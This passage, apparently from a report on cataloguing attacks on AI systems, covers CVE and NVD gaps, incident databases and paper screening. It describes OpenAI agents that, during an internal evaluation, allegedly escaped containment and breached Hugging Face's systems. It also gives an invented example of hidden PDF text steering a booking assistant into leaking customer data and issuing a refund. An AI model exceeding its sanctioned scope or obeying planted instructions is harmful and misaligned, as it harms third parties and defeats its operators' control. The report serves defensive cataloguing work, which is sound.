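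| Weakness type | Records with chosen weakness labels | Records with no label or a general one | Ordinary software with the same weakness | Missed, unless the filter admits all injection flaws |
| Language model | Records that a model judges to be AI-related | Flaws whose text leaves out the AI component | Whatever the instructions leave unclear | Probably found |

Product lists go out of date, as catalogues do. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel developer, counted CVEs by vendor for the first half of 2026 and found 495 under OpenClaw, the AI agent whose one-click flaw MITRE investigated in February. A product list last revised in 2025 would probably have missed all of them. Another 1,308 records had "n/a" as the vendor, so filtering by vendor would miss any AI products among them.

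Keyword searches find new products more easily but also return unrelated records. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026), a study of GitHub advisories, searched for terms including "gpt", "chroma" and "mcp". But GPT is also a disk partitioning scheme, and chroma is also the colour part of a video signal. The researchers then annotated the results by hand, which is manageable for a few hundred advisories but not for a hundred thousand.

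Weakness types work worst. CVE records take them from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard list of software weaknesses. CWE has a type for prompt injection, but EchoLeak's record doesn't use it. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* (Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues), a report from the security vendor TrendAI, had a weakness type for only 664 of 6,086 AI-related records. Gaps in TrendAI's own database may partly explain the low share. The most common type was cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run hostile code in a web page and affects websites of every kind.

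A language model can judge a record by its meaning, so it can tell whether the record is about a disk partition or a chatbot. But running a model over every record costs money, and TrendAI had the model check only the records that a keyword search returned. Records without any of the keywords never reached the model.

Even a fairly accurate filter returns many irrelevant records when relevant ones are rare. Suppose 4,000 of 100,000 records concern AI. A filter that finds 90% of them and wrongly includes 1% of the others returns 3,600 relevant records and 960 irrelevant ones, a precision of 0.79. If it wrongly includes 5% of the others, it returns 4,800 irrelevant records and precision falls to 0.43.

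Misses are harder to measure, because somebody has to read the rejected records to find them. If a person reads 300 random rejects and finds nothing about AI, the true share could still be as high as 1%. (By the "rule of three", the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3/*n* after *n* clean cases.) With some 95,000 rejects, that is up to about 950 missed records, nearly a quarter of the 4,000. Reading 3,000 rejects and still finding nothing would lower the limit to about 95.

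### How the rule changes the count

TrendAI's count is the most widely usable one that covers a whole year. Girnus and colleagues found 2,130 AI-related CVEs in 2025, 4.4% of the 48,164 in their database and 34.6% more than in 2024. This is one vendor's count, based on its own rule for which CVEs are AI-related, and the method note gives no error rate for the keyword search or the model.

More than half of the AI-related records since 2018 concern graphics processors and other hardware. Readers can use the report's breakdown to see how the 2025 count changes under narrower definitions.

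| Definition | Records in 2025 | Share of all CVEs |
|---|---|---|
| All eight of TrendAI's subcategories | 2,130 | 4.4% |
| Leaving out every record labelled GPU or AI hardware | about 1,220 | 2.5% |
| Language-model tools and applications | 756 | 1.6% |
| AI agents | 263 | 0.5% |
| MCP servers | 95 | 0.2% |

(The second row is an estimate. TrendAI forecasts 1,000 to 1,300 hardware records for 2026 and calls this a rise of 10% to 43%, which implies about 909 in 2025. The subcategories overlap, so the rows don't add up.)

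The last row covers the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools, and its counts suggest an error. TrendAI counts 102 MCP records from 2018 to 2025, with 95 in 2025 and none in 2024. That leaves seven from 2023 or earlier, but Anthropic only introduced the protocol in November 2024. Either the filter wrongly matched seven older records, perhaps because "MCP" has other meanings, or the total includes a few records from 2026.

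Academic researchers using other rules get very different numbers. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* found 295 advisories that mention language-model components between January 2025 and January 2026, less than half of TrendAI's 756 for language-model tools in 2025 alone. Part of the difference comes from the source, GitHub's database, which covers open-source packages and leaves out most commercial products. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025) collected 529 CVEs from a selection of projects, and its totals depend heavily on that selection. For example, 21 of the CVEs came from two frameworks for retrieval, the method of giving a model documents to answer from.

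The definition of an AI vulnerability affects the count most when it excludes ordinary software bugs. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), a legal and policy report, looked only for vulnerabilities in machine-learning models themselves and identified one in NVD as of September 2022. That vulnerability let an attacker build a copy of Proofpoint's email filter and use it to learn how to evade the original. By comparison, TrendAI's rule gives 1,112 AI-related CVEs for 2018 to 2021 alone.

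It's safer to collect vulnerability reports broadly and label each one by whether the product is an AI system and whether the attack depends on its being one. The catalogue's maintainer can then change the definition of an AI vulnerability later without collecting everything again. A search limited to flaws in models would miss EchoLeak, which depended on both the model and how Copilot handled emails and links. Without the labels, the catalogue would also include bugs such as cross-site scripting in a chatbot's settings page, which add nothing to a list of attacks on AI.

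### NVD's "Not Scheduled" records

Many security tools get CVE records from NVD rather than directly from the CVE list, and rely on NVD's enrichment, the fields that NIST's analysts add. Product and weakness filters often depend on these fields, which NVD has left blank for many records since April 2026.

NIST announced the change on 15 April. NVD now gives priority to flaws on the KEV list, in software the US federal government uses, and in "critical software" as a 2021 executive order defines it. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that all other CVEs still enter the database, but with the status "Not Scheduled". NVD also stopped routine work on unenriched records from before 1 March. Anyone can email NVD to ask it to enrich a particular record.

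Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* lists the kinds of software that count as critical, which include operating systems, web browsers and backup tools but not AI software. An AI product can still qualify if a federal agency uses it, which probably covers Microsoft's Copilot but not a new open-source agent framework. However, catalogue maintainers most need evidence about new products.

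An NVD search by product name misses any record whose product field is blank, and gives no warning. The keeper sees a lower count and may conclude that AI vulnerabilities have become rarer. To find the missing records, the keeper can check the product and weakness fields in the CVE list, where the issuer may have filled them in, and search the descriptions as well. CISA's enrichment programme, Vulnrichment, can fill some of the remaining gaps.

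NVD will also stop routinely adding its own severity score when the issuer has supplied one. For a flaw like EchoLeak, users would probably see only Microsoft's score of 9.3, with no sign that other analysts might rate it lower.

NIST made the change because its analysts couldn't keep up. CVE submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. NVD enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. That is about 3,500 a month, and almost five times as many CVEs came in during October 2026.

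Understaffing also contributed to the backlog. Help Net Security's *How NIST fumbled management of the National Vulnerability Database* summarises an investigation by the inspector general of the US Department of Commerce, which oversees NIST. The analysts are contractors, and their contract lapsed in February 2024. NIST had known for two years that it would need a new one, but the programme lacked adequate staff until late November. The backlog stood at about 13,000 when NIST promised to clear it by September 2024, and it had passed 27,000 by the end of 2025.

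The inspector general also found that NIST had no strategic plan for the database and communicated poorly with its users. Analysts spent much of their time on severity scores, although nearly 80% of submissions already had a score. CISA's Vulnrichment often repeated the same work on the same records, and both agencies were paying the same contractor. These findings suggest that NIST could have enriched more records with the same staff, although greater efficiency would not have been enough to handle a fivefold rise.

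In August 2026 NIST asked the public how to modernise NVD with more automation. The request had 30 questions and a deadline of 13 October (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). NVD already takes in new CVE records within about an hour, so the delay comes from the analysis that follows. Language models could plausibly propose a product name and weakness type from a description, a form of extraction that a later section covers.

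*The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* (Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek), from the Institute for Security and Technology and the Software Safety Institute, proposes four structural changes to rebuild the wider CVE system, which goes well beyond automating NVD. CISA has been working on the records themselves, and in September it set out a framework for better CVE data (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*). If issuers wrote fuller records, NVD's analysts would have less to add.

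### AI weaknesses that rarely get a CVE number

CVE suits a flaw in a particular version of a product that the vendor can patch. Many weaknesses in AI systems don't fit that description.

A jailbreak, a prompt that makes a model ignore its rules, may work three times in ten. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI, notes that models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states. A tester can measure how often the jailbreak works, but there may be no point at which the flaw is clearly present or fixed.

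The provider of a hosted chatbot can change it at any time, and customers have no version number to check and nothing to install. Flaws in hosted services can still get CVE numbers, as EchoLeak did, but that depends largely on whether the provider wants to publish a record.

Some flaws have no patch. For example, indirect prompt injection can affect any assistant that reads outside text, and vendors can reduce the risk but not remove it. *FLARE-AI* says that such a flaw often affects models from several providers. CVE can give each product's case its own number, but there is no vendor to whom the general weakness can be reported.

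*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) used keywords and a trained classifier to find 312,868 security-related discussions in AI projects on GitHub and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Fewer than 0.1% had a CVE number, which shows that developers discuss security problems in places that a CVE collector doesn't check. The figure doesn't measure the share of AI vulnerabilities missing from CVE, because a discussion can be a question, a duplicate or a false alarm.

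AVID set out to record flaws of this kind, including those with no attacker, and its taxonomy sorts them by the stage of development at which they arise. Krawczyk and colleagues found 40 vulnerabilities on its website, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023, along with ten reports, the latest from 2025. The CVE list now gains more records than that in two hours. AVID's scope is wide enough, so it probably lacks contributors. Hardly anyone expects a flaw to have an AVID number, whereas software vendors' customers expect a CVE number for a serious one.

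### Whether to extend CVE or build a separate system

Researchers have argued since at least 2021 about whether model flaws should get CVE numbers. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring and Householder (2021) used a thought experiment to follow a flaw with a CVE number from discovery to response. They saw no clear line of communication between the academics who find weaknesses in machine learning and the teams who run systems built on it. Assigning CVE numbers could help create one, because those teams already use CVE to decide what to fix, and would introduce the academics to the practical side of security.

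CVE's infrastructure is also a strong reason to use it for AI flaws. It already has hundreds of issuers, a common format and thousands of tools that read that format. Few of the people who need to act on a flaw would hear about it if it were numbered in another system.

*Building Trust* (2024) argues for a separate system, on the grounds that a claim about a model's behaviour needs statistical evidence, which CVE doesn't require, and that problems such as bias often fall outside the definition of a security vulnerability. It proposes that a neutral body confirm that each hazard is real and then assign it a new kind of number, a "CFE".

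*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) also proposes CFE numbers, and defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. Reviewers can test reports against this definition only if developers publish what they intend. A developer who describes a model's purpose vaguely would have fewer recognised flaws than one who describes it precisely.

The two sides agree on some cases. EchoLeak was a security flaw in one company's product, and CVE covered it, though in little detail. A model that rates films differently by country involves no attacker, so it doesn't belong in CVE. They mainly disagree about jailbreaks and prompt injection, which are clearly security problems but have no clear test and often no patch.

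A separate system for AI vulnerabilities could record success rates and lists of affected models, which have no standard place in a CVE record. But AVID already offers separate identifiers, and few people have used them. A neutral body running such a system would also need staff to check every claim, and NVD's backlog shows how quickly this work can exceed a public agency's capacity. Adding a few optional fields to CVE records would be a smaller change, and vendors would be more likely to fill them in.

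## Collecting from incident records and research papers

Many attacks on AI systems never get a CVE number, so the people who maintain a catalogue also have to collect incident records and research papers. An incident record is evidence that something happened, but it usually contains little about the method. A paper explains the method in detail, often before any attacker has used it, but the attack may never work outside the laboratory.

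### How the AI Incident Database builds a record

When someone submits a news article or other public document to the AI Incident Database, an editor attaches it to a new or existing incident record. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), an early paper on the database, gives several reasons for attaching many reports to one incident. People often disagree about how to describe an incident fairly, and different writers use different words, so more searches will find it. This is especially useful in security, where a search for "prompt injection" misses EchoLeak's CVE record but would probably find a group of news stories about the same flaw.

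The AI Incident Database had more than 750 incidents in September 2024, and its incident numbers passed 1,600 in July 2026. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of incident that are hard to record.

Some incidents have no clear dates. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody can say exactly when the faulty part of the process began or when the harm to the families ended. In security, data poisoning is similarly hard to date. An attacker may plant false material in training data months before anyone trains a model on it, and the harm comes later still.

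Other incidents repeat, and the editors can't write thousands of records when a popular chatbot makes the same mistake with thousands of people. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) introduced the "variant" for these repeats. A variant has the same causes and AI system as a known incident, and similar harms. Its identifier is the incident's number followed by a variant number. A variant is narrower than a technique. If criminals had used EchoLeak against 500 companies, the editors could have recorded one incident with 499 variants. ShadowLeak would still have needed its own record, because it affected a different product.

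Harm to society as a whole is hard to record because it may have no identifiable victim. Paeth and colleagues give the example of YouTube's recommendations, which reportedly showed more election-fraud content to people who already doubted the result. Most security incidents have a clear victim, so this problem matters less for a threat catalogue.

Missing facts matter more. The editors work from public documents and often can't find out which model was involved or how many people it harmed. Sometimes nobody can, because the operator kept no logs or an attacker destroyed them, and a legal duty to report wouldn't recover that information. One group of annotators handles this sensibly by labelling each technical cause "known" or "potential" and keeping the passage of text behind the label, so later readers can see where it came from. The group had done this for only 188 incidents when Paeth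 and colleagues wrote.

Editors at the AI Incident Database don't try to settle every dispute of fact, according to the guide they use. A catalogue keeper should therefore read the reports attached to a record before citing it as proof that an attack worked.

### The OECD's automated monitor

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor collects incidents from the news with very little human work. Event Registry, a news service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". The monitor takes the events tagged with AI-related terms, about 1,000 a day. A small language model removes those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) or unrelated. The models then label each article in an event, and the most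 common label becomes the event's label.

Another model uses three articles from highly ranked outlets to write a title, summary and other details. To avoid duplicates, the software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model determines whether the new event belongs with any of them.

Very few events get through. OECD gives an average of about 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another, or roughly 3,700 and 11,000 a year. The methodology gives no error rates. As with filters for CVE records, small errors would matter a lot. With 10 genuine events a day, wrongly admitting 1% of the rest would produce about as many false entries as real ones.

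Timing is a bigger problem for security incidents. The monitor collects articles about an event for four days, and the OECD warns that it is likely to misclassify later articles as a separate event. It also writes each summary only once, when it creates the entry. This works fairly well for a car crash, where most of the coverage comes within days. But investigating a break-in can take weeks, and by then the monitor has stopped adding articles to the original event.

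### Unreported attacks and missing detail

Both collections depend on somebody making the incident public. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that existing databases contain only public reports and voluntary submissions, which mostly give high-level information. If a bank discovers that someone has manipulated its fraud model and tells nobody, neither collection will record it. A small company might publish an account on its own website but get no press coverage. The AI Incident Database could include that account if someone submitted it, but the OECD monitor would miss it.

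A keeper can get a rough idea of how much is missing by comparing the two collections. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two catches, and the same arithmetic works here. If one collection has 40 security incidents for a given year, the other has 50, and 20 appear in both, the estimated total is:

40 × 50 / 20 = 100

The two collections together hold 70 distinct incidents, so about 30 are missing from both. This estimate assumes that appearing in one collection doesn't make an incident more likely to appear in the other. That is false when both rely heavily on the press, because a front-page story will get into both. The overlap is therefore too large and the estimated total too small. The calculation also leaves out attacks that victims kept secret, so the total is best treated as a minimum.

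Press coverage also leaves out most of what a threat catalogue needs. Journalists write for people who want to know who was harmed and who was to blame, so they have little reason to include the model version or the defences that failed. The operator usually has this information. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a draft of its code of practice listed the chain of events and a root cause analysis among the details to report. But these reports go to the authorities, so they will improve public catalogues only if the authorities publish them.

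### The fields of a security incident report

Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, propose a taxonomy for reporting AI security incidents. They asked twelve experts from red teaming, the security industry, AI governance and market oversight what they would want in a report. They combined the answers with the fields in existing databases and in model cards, the standard descriptions that developers publish with their models, and arrived at 30 fields after several rounds of discussion.

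| Part | Fields |
|---|---|
| Record | Incident ID; reporter; reporter's organisation; date |
| AI system | Model type; version; detailed specification; stage of development or use; physical or digital setting; intended use; actual use; origin of the data; origin of the weights; origin of the code; system prompt |
| Incident | Whether it was a test or a real attack; root cause; malicious intent; attack type; target; hardware; who had access to what; security measures; fail-safe measures |
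| Consequences | Rules broken; harm; effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability; whether other systems are at risk |
| Other | Links to related incidents; comments |

(The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a developer gives a model before any user types anything.)

Half of the experts suggested recording the model type, and half suggested recording malicious intent. A quarter asked for the exact version. Only one suggested the system prompt, and only one suggested the hardware or the access rights. The experts were listing fields they wanted, so they didn't necessarily reject the ones they left out. Even so, the interviews are weak evidence that the industry wants all 30 fields.

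Three of the researchers then tried the draft on incidents from existing databases. They mostly agreed, but differed on how to classify harm, a subject in which two of them had much less background than the third, and on whether an incident could affect other AI systems. The second disagreement is a problem for a threat catalogue, because whether an attack would work on other systems is what separates a general technique from a one-off flaw. Bieringer and colleagues found no standard way to assess this.

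They also anticipate the objection that so many questions would burden reporters. They reply that developers can copy much of the information from model cards, and that the list is an ideal rather than a minimum. Companies may be harder to persuade to give up secrecy, because a researcher may need the model itself to reproduce an attack, and its owner has good commercial reasons to withhold it. An exact version number at least lets people refer to the model without having a copy.

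Public documents can fill some of these fields but rarely all. For EchoLeak, a keeper who combined the CVE record with Reddy and Gujral's paper could complete far more of the report than with either source alone.

Bieringer and colleagues compared nine incident collections in June 2024 and judged that only one, with just 32 incidents, focused on AI security. It was also the only one that used anonymous reports, which are probably the most practical way to learn about attacks that companies won't discuss in public.

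### Revising the record of the Hugging Face attack

A record written in the first week of an investigation usually contains errors. For example, the known facts about the July 2026 attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face kept changing for six weeks. The company disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Detailed reports followed on 26 August.

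| Date in 2026 | New information | What an editor has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an autonomous AI agent | Open a record with the attacker unknown |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | Add the operator and the test setting |
| By 29 July | Hugging Face gives exact dates for the attack | Check the start date |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report | Link related activity from May and early July |

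The attack's start date shows the trouble this causes. AI Incident Database's *インシデント 1604*, a Japanese version of the record from 24 July, dates the attack to 11 July. The editor's note explains that this date was inferred from Hugging Face's mention of activity over the weekend before the disclosure. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), the monitor's machine-written entry, also gives 11 July as the start date. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July, using new information from Hugging Face, that the attack had begun on 9 July. Two weeks later, the AI Incident Database record had grown to twelve reports but still gave the date as 11 July.

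Both dates may be defensible, if the attack began on 9 July and reached Hugging Face's own systems two days later. The start is even harder to define because OpenAI's technical report describes related activity by its agents as early as May. When a database has only one date field per incident, the editor has to choose one date, and readers can't tell what it refers to without the editor's note.

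The list of victims also needed care. Fortune describes a corrected statement about Modal, a cloud computing company. The agents had compromised a system that one of Modal's customers was running on its infrastructure, not the infrastructure itself. A catalogue keeper who copied the earlier version and never checked it again would list the wrong victim.

(Translated records bring errors of their own. The software behind the Japanese version translated Hugging Face's name literally in the title, as "hug face", so a search of the Japanese titles for the company would miss the incident.)

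*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) proposes a reporting format that would handle most of this. Reporters file an initial report, then follow-ups and a final report, all linked by one ID. In the initial report, they mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown. On 16 July, the reporter would have marked the attacker "unknown" and the start date "estimated", so readers would have known to check both again later. A catalogue keeper can apply the same labels to records from elsewhere, and should store every version of a record, as with CVE records.

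The OECD monitor is badly suited to incidents like this one. The August reports came out nearly six weeks after the disclosure, far outside the monitor's four-day window. Unless the check for similar summaries caught them, they would have become a separate entry, and anyone counting entries would have counted one attack twice.

Someone or something gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026, but the Australian government was not told until 10 September, 84 days later. A catalogue's lag is measured from the first public evidence, so it normally excludes this kind of delay, and more frequent releases can't shorten it. An incident record therefore needs separate dates for when the event happened, when somebody discovered it, when the victim learned of it and when it became public. If the record gave only the date it became public, the Medicare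 incident would appear to have happened in September.

### Naming the attacker when it is an AI system under test

OpenAI was running an internal evaluation of its models' hacking abilities when the models attacked Hugging Face. A record with a single field for the attacker will mislead people about a case like this. If the field contains "OpenAI", readers will assume that the company ordered the attack. If it contains only a model's name, they won't learn who was running the model and could have stopped it.

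The "alleged implicated AI systems" field in the AI Incident Database's record includes two alleged attackers (GPT-5.6 Sol and an unidentified unreleased OpenAI model), the target (Hugging Face's production infrastructure) and a cybersecurity evaluation (ExploitGym). A reader couldn't tell from that field alone what attacked what.

Bieringer and colleagues' taxonomy doesn't solve the problem. It excludes the use of AI to carry out attacks, doesn't handle AI agents and leaves the identity of the attacker to future work. Its field for malicious intent is also too simple. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, so an editor would have to enter "no". But the taxonomy's example of a "no" is a user who innocently gave a medical model the wrong kind of case. Defenders need to be able to distinguish that from an AI system breaking into another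 company's computers without a person's instruction.

It would be clearer to record the system that acted, the organisation that ran it and the intentions of the people involved in separate fields:

| Field | Entry for the Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Acting system | AI agents, allegedly using GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model |
| Operator | OpenAI |
| Setting | Internal cybersecurity evaluation |
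| Human intent | Not malicious, according to Hugging Face's chief executive |
| Target | Hugging Face's production systems |
| Basis for attribution | OpenAI's announcement of 21 July 2026 |

The last row matters because an attribution can change, and because an operator's own account is a different kind of evidence from an outside investigator's. The same fields would work for an ordinary criminal who uses a chatbot to write malware, with the criminal as the operator and the intent as malicious.

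A keeper of a catalogue such as ATLAS also has to record whether AI systems carried out an attack, were its target, or both. AI systems carried out the attack in the Hugging Face case, while most ATLAS entries describe attacks on AI systems. Some incidents are both, for example when an attacker's agent plants instructions for a victim's agent to read. This label lets the keeper collect all of these cases without counting every AI-assisted break-in as evidence of a new way to attack AI.

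### Finding and screening research papers

The living systematic review, used in medicine, is a good model for keeping up with a growing literature. In a systematic review, researchers search for papers with a published query and select them by published rules. In a living review, they also repeat the search on a schedule and update their conclusions when new papers justify it. A catalogue keeper can do the same each month, reading only the papers that are new since the last search.

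The query should contain plain descriptions of attacks as well as the catalogue's own names for them, since researchers often invent names for new attacks. Checking which papers cite known attacks also helps, because a paper on a new attack will usually cite earlier ones even if it uses none of their vocabulary. The keeper can test the query on a set of relevant papers found by other means. If it returns 17 out of 20, its recall is roughly 85%, and the three it missed will probably suggest terms to add.

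Screeners normally read titles and abstracts to remove obviously irrelevant papers, then read the full text of the rest. For a threat catalogue, a reasonable rule is to keep any paper that describes an attack on an AI system in enough detail to say what the attacker needs and what happens. Discarding papers about defences based on their titles and abstracts alone is a mistake, because researchers often devise new attacks to test a defence and mention them only in the body of the paper.

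A language model can rank the results so that people read the most promising ones first. A common shortcut is to stop after, say, 50 irrelevant papers in a row, but this can miss many relevant ones. If 2% of the unread papers are relevant and they come in random order, the chance of 50 irrelevant ones in a row is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. With 3,000 papers unread, the keeper would miss about 60 relevant ones by stopping there.

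A safer method is to check a random sample of the unread papers, as with rejected CVE records. Suppose a query returns 4,800 papers, and the keeper reads the top 1,500 and finds 380 relevant. A random sample of 300 from the other 3,300 contains two more. That suggests about 22 relevant papers among the unread ones, and a recall of 380/402, or 95%. But because the sample contained only two, the true share of relevant papers among the unread ones could plausibly be as high as 2.1%, which would mean about 70 missed papers and a recall of 84%. The keeper can then decide whether to go on reading.

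A recall of 80% or 90% may not be enough, because the misses fall mainly on new threats. If a search finds each paper with probability *r* and the misses are independent, the chance of missing a threat described in *k* papers is (1 − *r*)ᵏ.

| Papers describing the threat | Threats missed at 80% recall | Threats missed at 50% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 3% |

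Even a poor search will find a well-known attack, because dozens of papers describe it. But the keeper is looking for new threats, which often appear in a single paper that a search with low recall can miss. The keeper may find a missed threat later, when other researchers write about it, so low recall often delays its addition to the catalogue. If no one else writes about it, the threat stays missing from the catalogue.

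### What to record about a tested attack

For each paper that passes screening, the keeper has to record the exact model version, the attacker's access and the date of the test, because an attack's success rate is nearly meaningless without them. Access ranges from "black-box", in which the attacker can only send queries and read the answers, to "white-box", in which the attacker can inspect the model itself. A white-box attack on a freely downloadable model may be impossible to carry out directly on a hosted one.

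*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for drawing attack graphs for applications built from several AI agents. An attack graph is a diagram of the steps an attacker could take through a system. The researchers needed to know which attacks worked on which models and found no equivalent of CVE with that information, so they created a database of language-model vulnerabilities.

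Each record has twelve attributes: the attack procedure, a description of it, the model version, OWASP's vulnerability category, ATLAS's tactic and technique, the type of tool the model can use and its permissions, the impact, the success rate, the severity and the source. Record 25, for example, describes an attack called Phantom Exfiltration against Llama3-Instruct-8B, with a success rate of 64% and a medium severity of 4.0 out of 10.

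The attributes don't include the test date, the attacker's access or the number of attempts. Tool permissions cover what the model may do, not what the attacker can see or change. The number of attempts affects how far to trust the rate. If 64% means 16 successes in 25 attempts, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 45% to 80%, but with 640 successes in 1,000 attempts the range narrows to 61% to 67%.

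The database identifies each record by its combination of procedure, model version and technique. This is sensible because a test on a new model creates a new record and leaves the old result unchanged. But if someone repeats a test on the same version, the new result has the same identifier as the old one, even though the provider of a hosted model may have changed the model without renaming it. Adding the test date to the identifier would fix this.

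Old success rates are most harmful when software uses them in calculations. ATAG estimates an agent's risk by multiplying the success rate by the agent's number of connections to other agents, and it multiplies the risks of each step along a path. If a path has two steps that each succeed 64% of the time, the product of the rates is about 0.41. If a newer model reduces each rate to 5%, the product falls to 0.0025, so the old figures would overstate the risk by a factor of about 160.

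Newer models aren't reliably safer, so old rates can't be corrected by discounting them a fixed amount per year. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) argues that larger and better-calibrated models can be more vulnerable to some jailbreaks, because attackers can exploit the models' own comparisons between answers. Attackers also improve their methods after publication. A rate measured on an old model therefore describes only that model at the time of the test, and the only way to get a current figure is to run the test again. Until someone does, the keeper should show the rate with its model and date, and leave it out of any current risk score.

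Gandhi and colleagues' database is also very small. Its 44 records cover 37 model versions and come from three papers and the researchers' own attacks. The team gave priority to papers that report a success rate. This suits their calculations but would be a poor rule for a catalogue, because some of the first papers on a new kind of attack only show that it is possible, without measuring how often it succeeds.

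### A search for threats missing from ATLAS

Foundjem and colleagues tried to automate much of this collection and use it to find gaps in ATLAS. They gave five AI agents separate tasks, such as searching for papers or extracting threats from them. The study covers 93 threats: 26 from ATLAS's case studies, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from research papers.

To find attacks in the incident database, they searched for keywords such as "attack" and also used cosine similarity. This method turns each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and measures the angle between two vectors **a** and **b**:

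similarity = **a** · **b** / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The similarity score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they have nothing in common. Searching by similarity can find an incident in which a journalist wrote that someone "tricked" a chatbot. A keyword search for "attack" would miss that incident and would also return stories about heart attacks. The researchers checked the results by following the links and reading the descriptions. The search returned 254 attacks from 2018 to 2024, at most 12 of which can be among the cases the study took from the database.

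To collect papers, they started from 14 well-known works and had a language model expand a short search query into a longer one. The longer query returned 4,820 articles from three academic search engines, and they picked 300 at random for the agents to read.

The study also collected popular machine-learning projects from GitHub, keeping 834 of the 916 that had more than 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks), and added 11 from a database of Python vulnerabilities. The total is 845, although the study's summary gives 854. The most frequent problems in these projects were denial of service, poor checking of inputs and buffer overflows, all familiar from ordinary software. These findings are useful to the people who maintain the projects but add little to a list of attacks on AI. The threshold of 1,000 stars also excludes most new projects, where unfamiliar flaws are more likely.

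The study reports several threats that ATLAS does not cover, including stealing commercial language models through their public interfaces, leaks of data that a model has memorised, and jailbreaks that an attacker refines by asking the model which of two attempts it prefers. The jailbreaks look most like a new technique. ATLAS has had an entry for data leakage from language models since 2023, so the leaks may be a more specific form of that entry. The comparison also used a version of ATLAS with only 52 techniques and 39 sub-techniques, so anyone using the list of gaps should first check it against the current, much larger catalogue.

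The random sample is a more serious weakness. Foundjem and colleagues chose its size to give a 7.5% margin of error at 99% confidence, which works well for estimating what share of papers discuss a topic such as data poisoning but poorly for finding rare threats. A threat that appears in only one of the 4,820 papers had a 6% chance of being in the sample, and one that appears in five had a 27% chance. Even if the agents read every sampled paper perfectly, they might have missed most of the new attacks.

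The query made this worse by requiring each paper to contain at least one established term, such as "data poisoning", "model inversion" or "backdoor attack". A paper about a new attack on AI agents could easily contain none of them. The study's finding that some threats were missing from ATLAS is therefore believable, but its list can't show how many others were missing.

The incidents it used also end in 2024, before EchoLeak, the OpenClaw flaw and the attack on Hugging Face. Judging by the AI Incident Database's numbering, more than half of the records it held in July 2026 were added after September 2024. The database is available for download, so repeating the incident search on newer records should be fairly easy, but the search for papers would need a new query first.

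## Extracting threats from text with language models

Most published systems for extracting structured statements from text read threat reports, in which security companies describe attacks on ordinary computers and networks. Researchers have tested very few on attacks against AI systems, but the procedure is much the same. This invented incident report, with numbered sentences, will serve as an example:

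> (1) On 3 March a customer uploaded a PDF itinerary to the booking assistant of Halden Travel, an online agency. (2) The PDF contained instructions in white text for the assistant to look up other customers' bookings. (3) The assistant searched the booking database and put the names and phone numbers of 40 customers into its reply. (4) A day later the customer used the same method to get a £300 refund voucher. (5) Halden switched the assistant off on 5 March and has found no sign that anyone obtained card details.

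### From a web page to a list of actions

The first step is to clean the document. A web page contains menus and links to other stories, and a model may extract an attack that appears only in the sidebar. SentinelOne's *From Narrative to Knowledge Graph*, a preliminary study by a security vendor, removes these parts and keeps the headings, paragraphs, lists and tables as plain text. This loses anything in a picture, and threat reports often show commands and code as screenshots. Software can read text from images, but it makes transcription errors. (Cleaning also doesn't remove instructions that someone has planted in a source to mislead the model, a problem for a later stage.)

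Long documents may then need splitting, mainly because a model asked to extract everything from a long text tends to leave things out. Current models can otherwise take in a whole report at once. But splitting breaks references between sentences. In the example, "the same method" in sentence 4 can't be understood without sentence 2. Overlapping the parts fixes most of these breaks but produces some duplicate records.

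Summarising is another way to handle long reports. *Time for aCTIon* (2023) describes an early extractor that condensed its reports, some of them over 6,000 words, before extracting threats. *Towards Effective Identification of Attack Techniques in Cyber Threat Intelligence Reports* (Nguyen, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) also used a model to summarise each report first. This is risky for a catalogue, because a summary could easily drop the one odd detail that makes an attack new.

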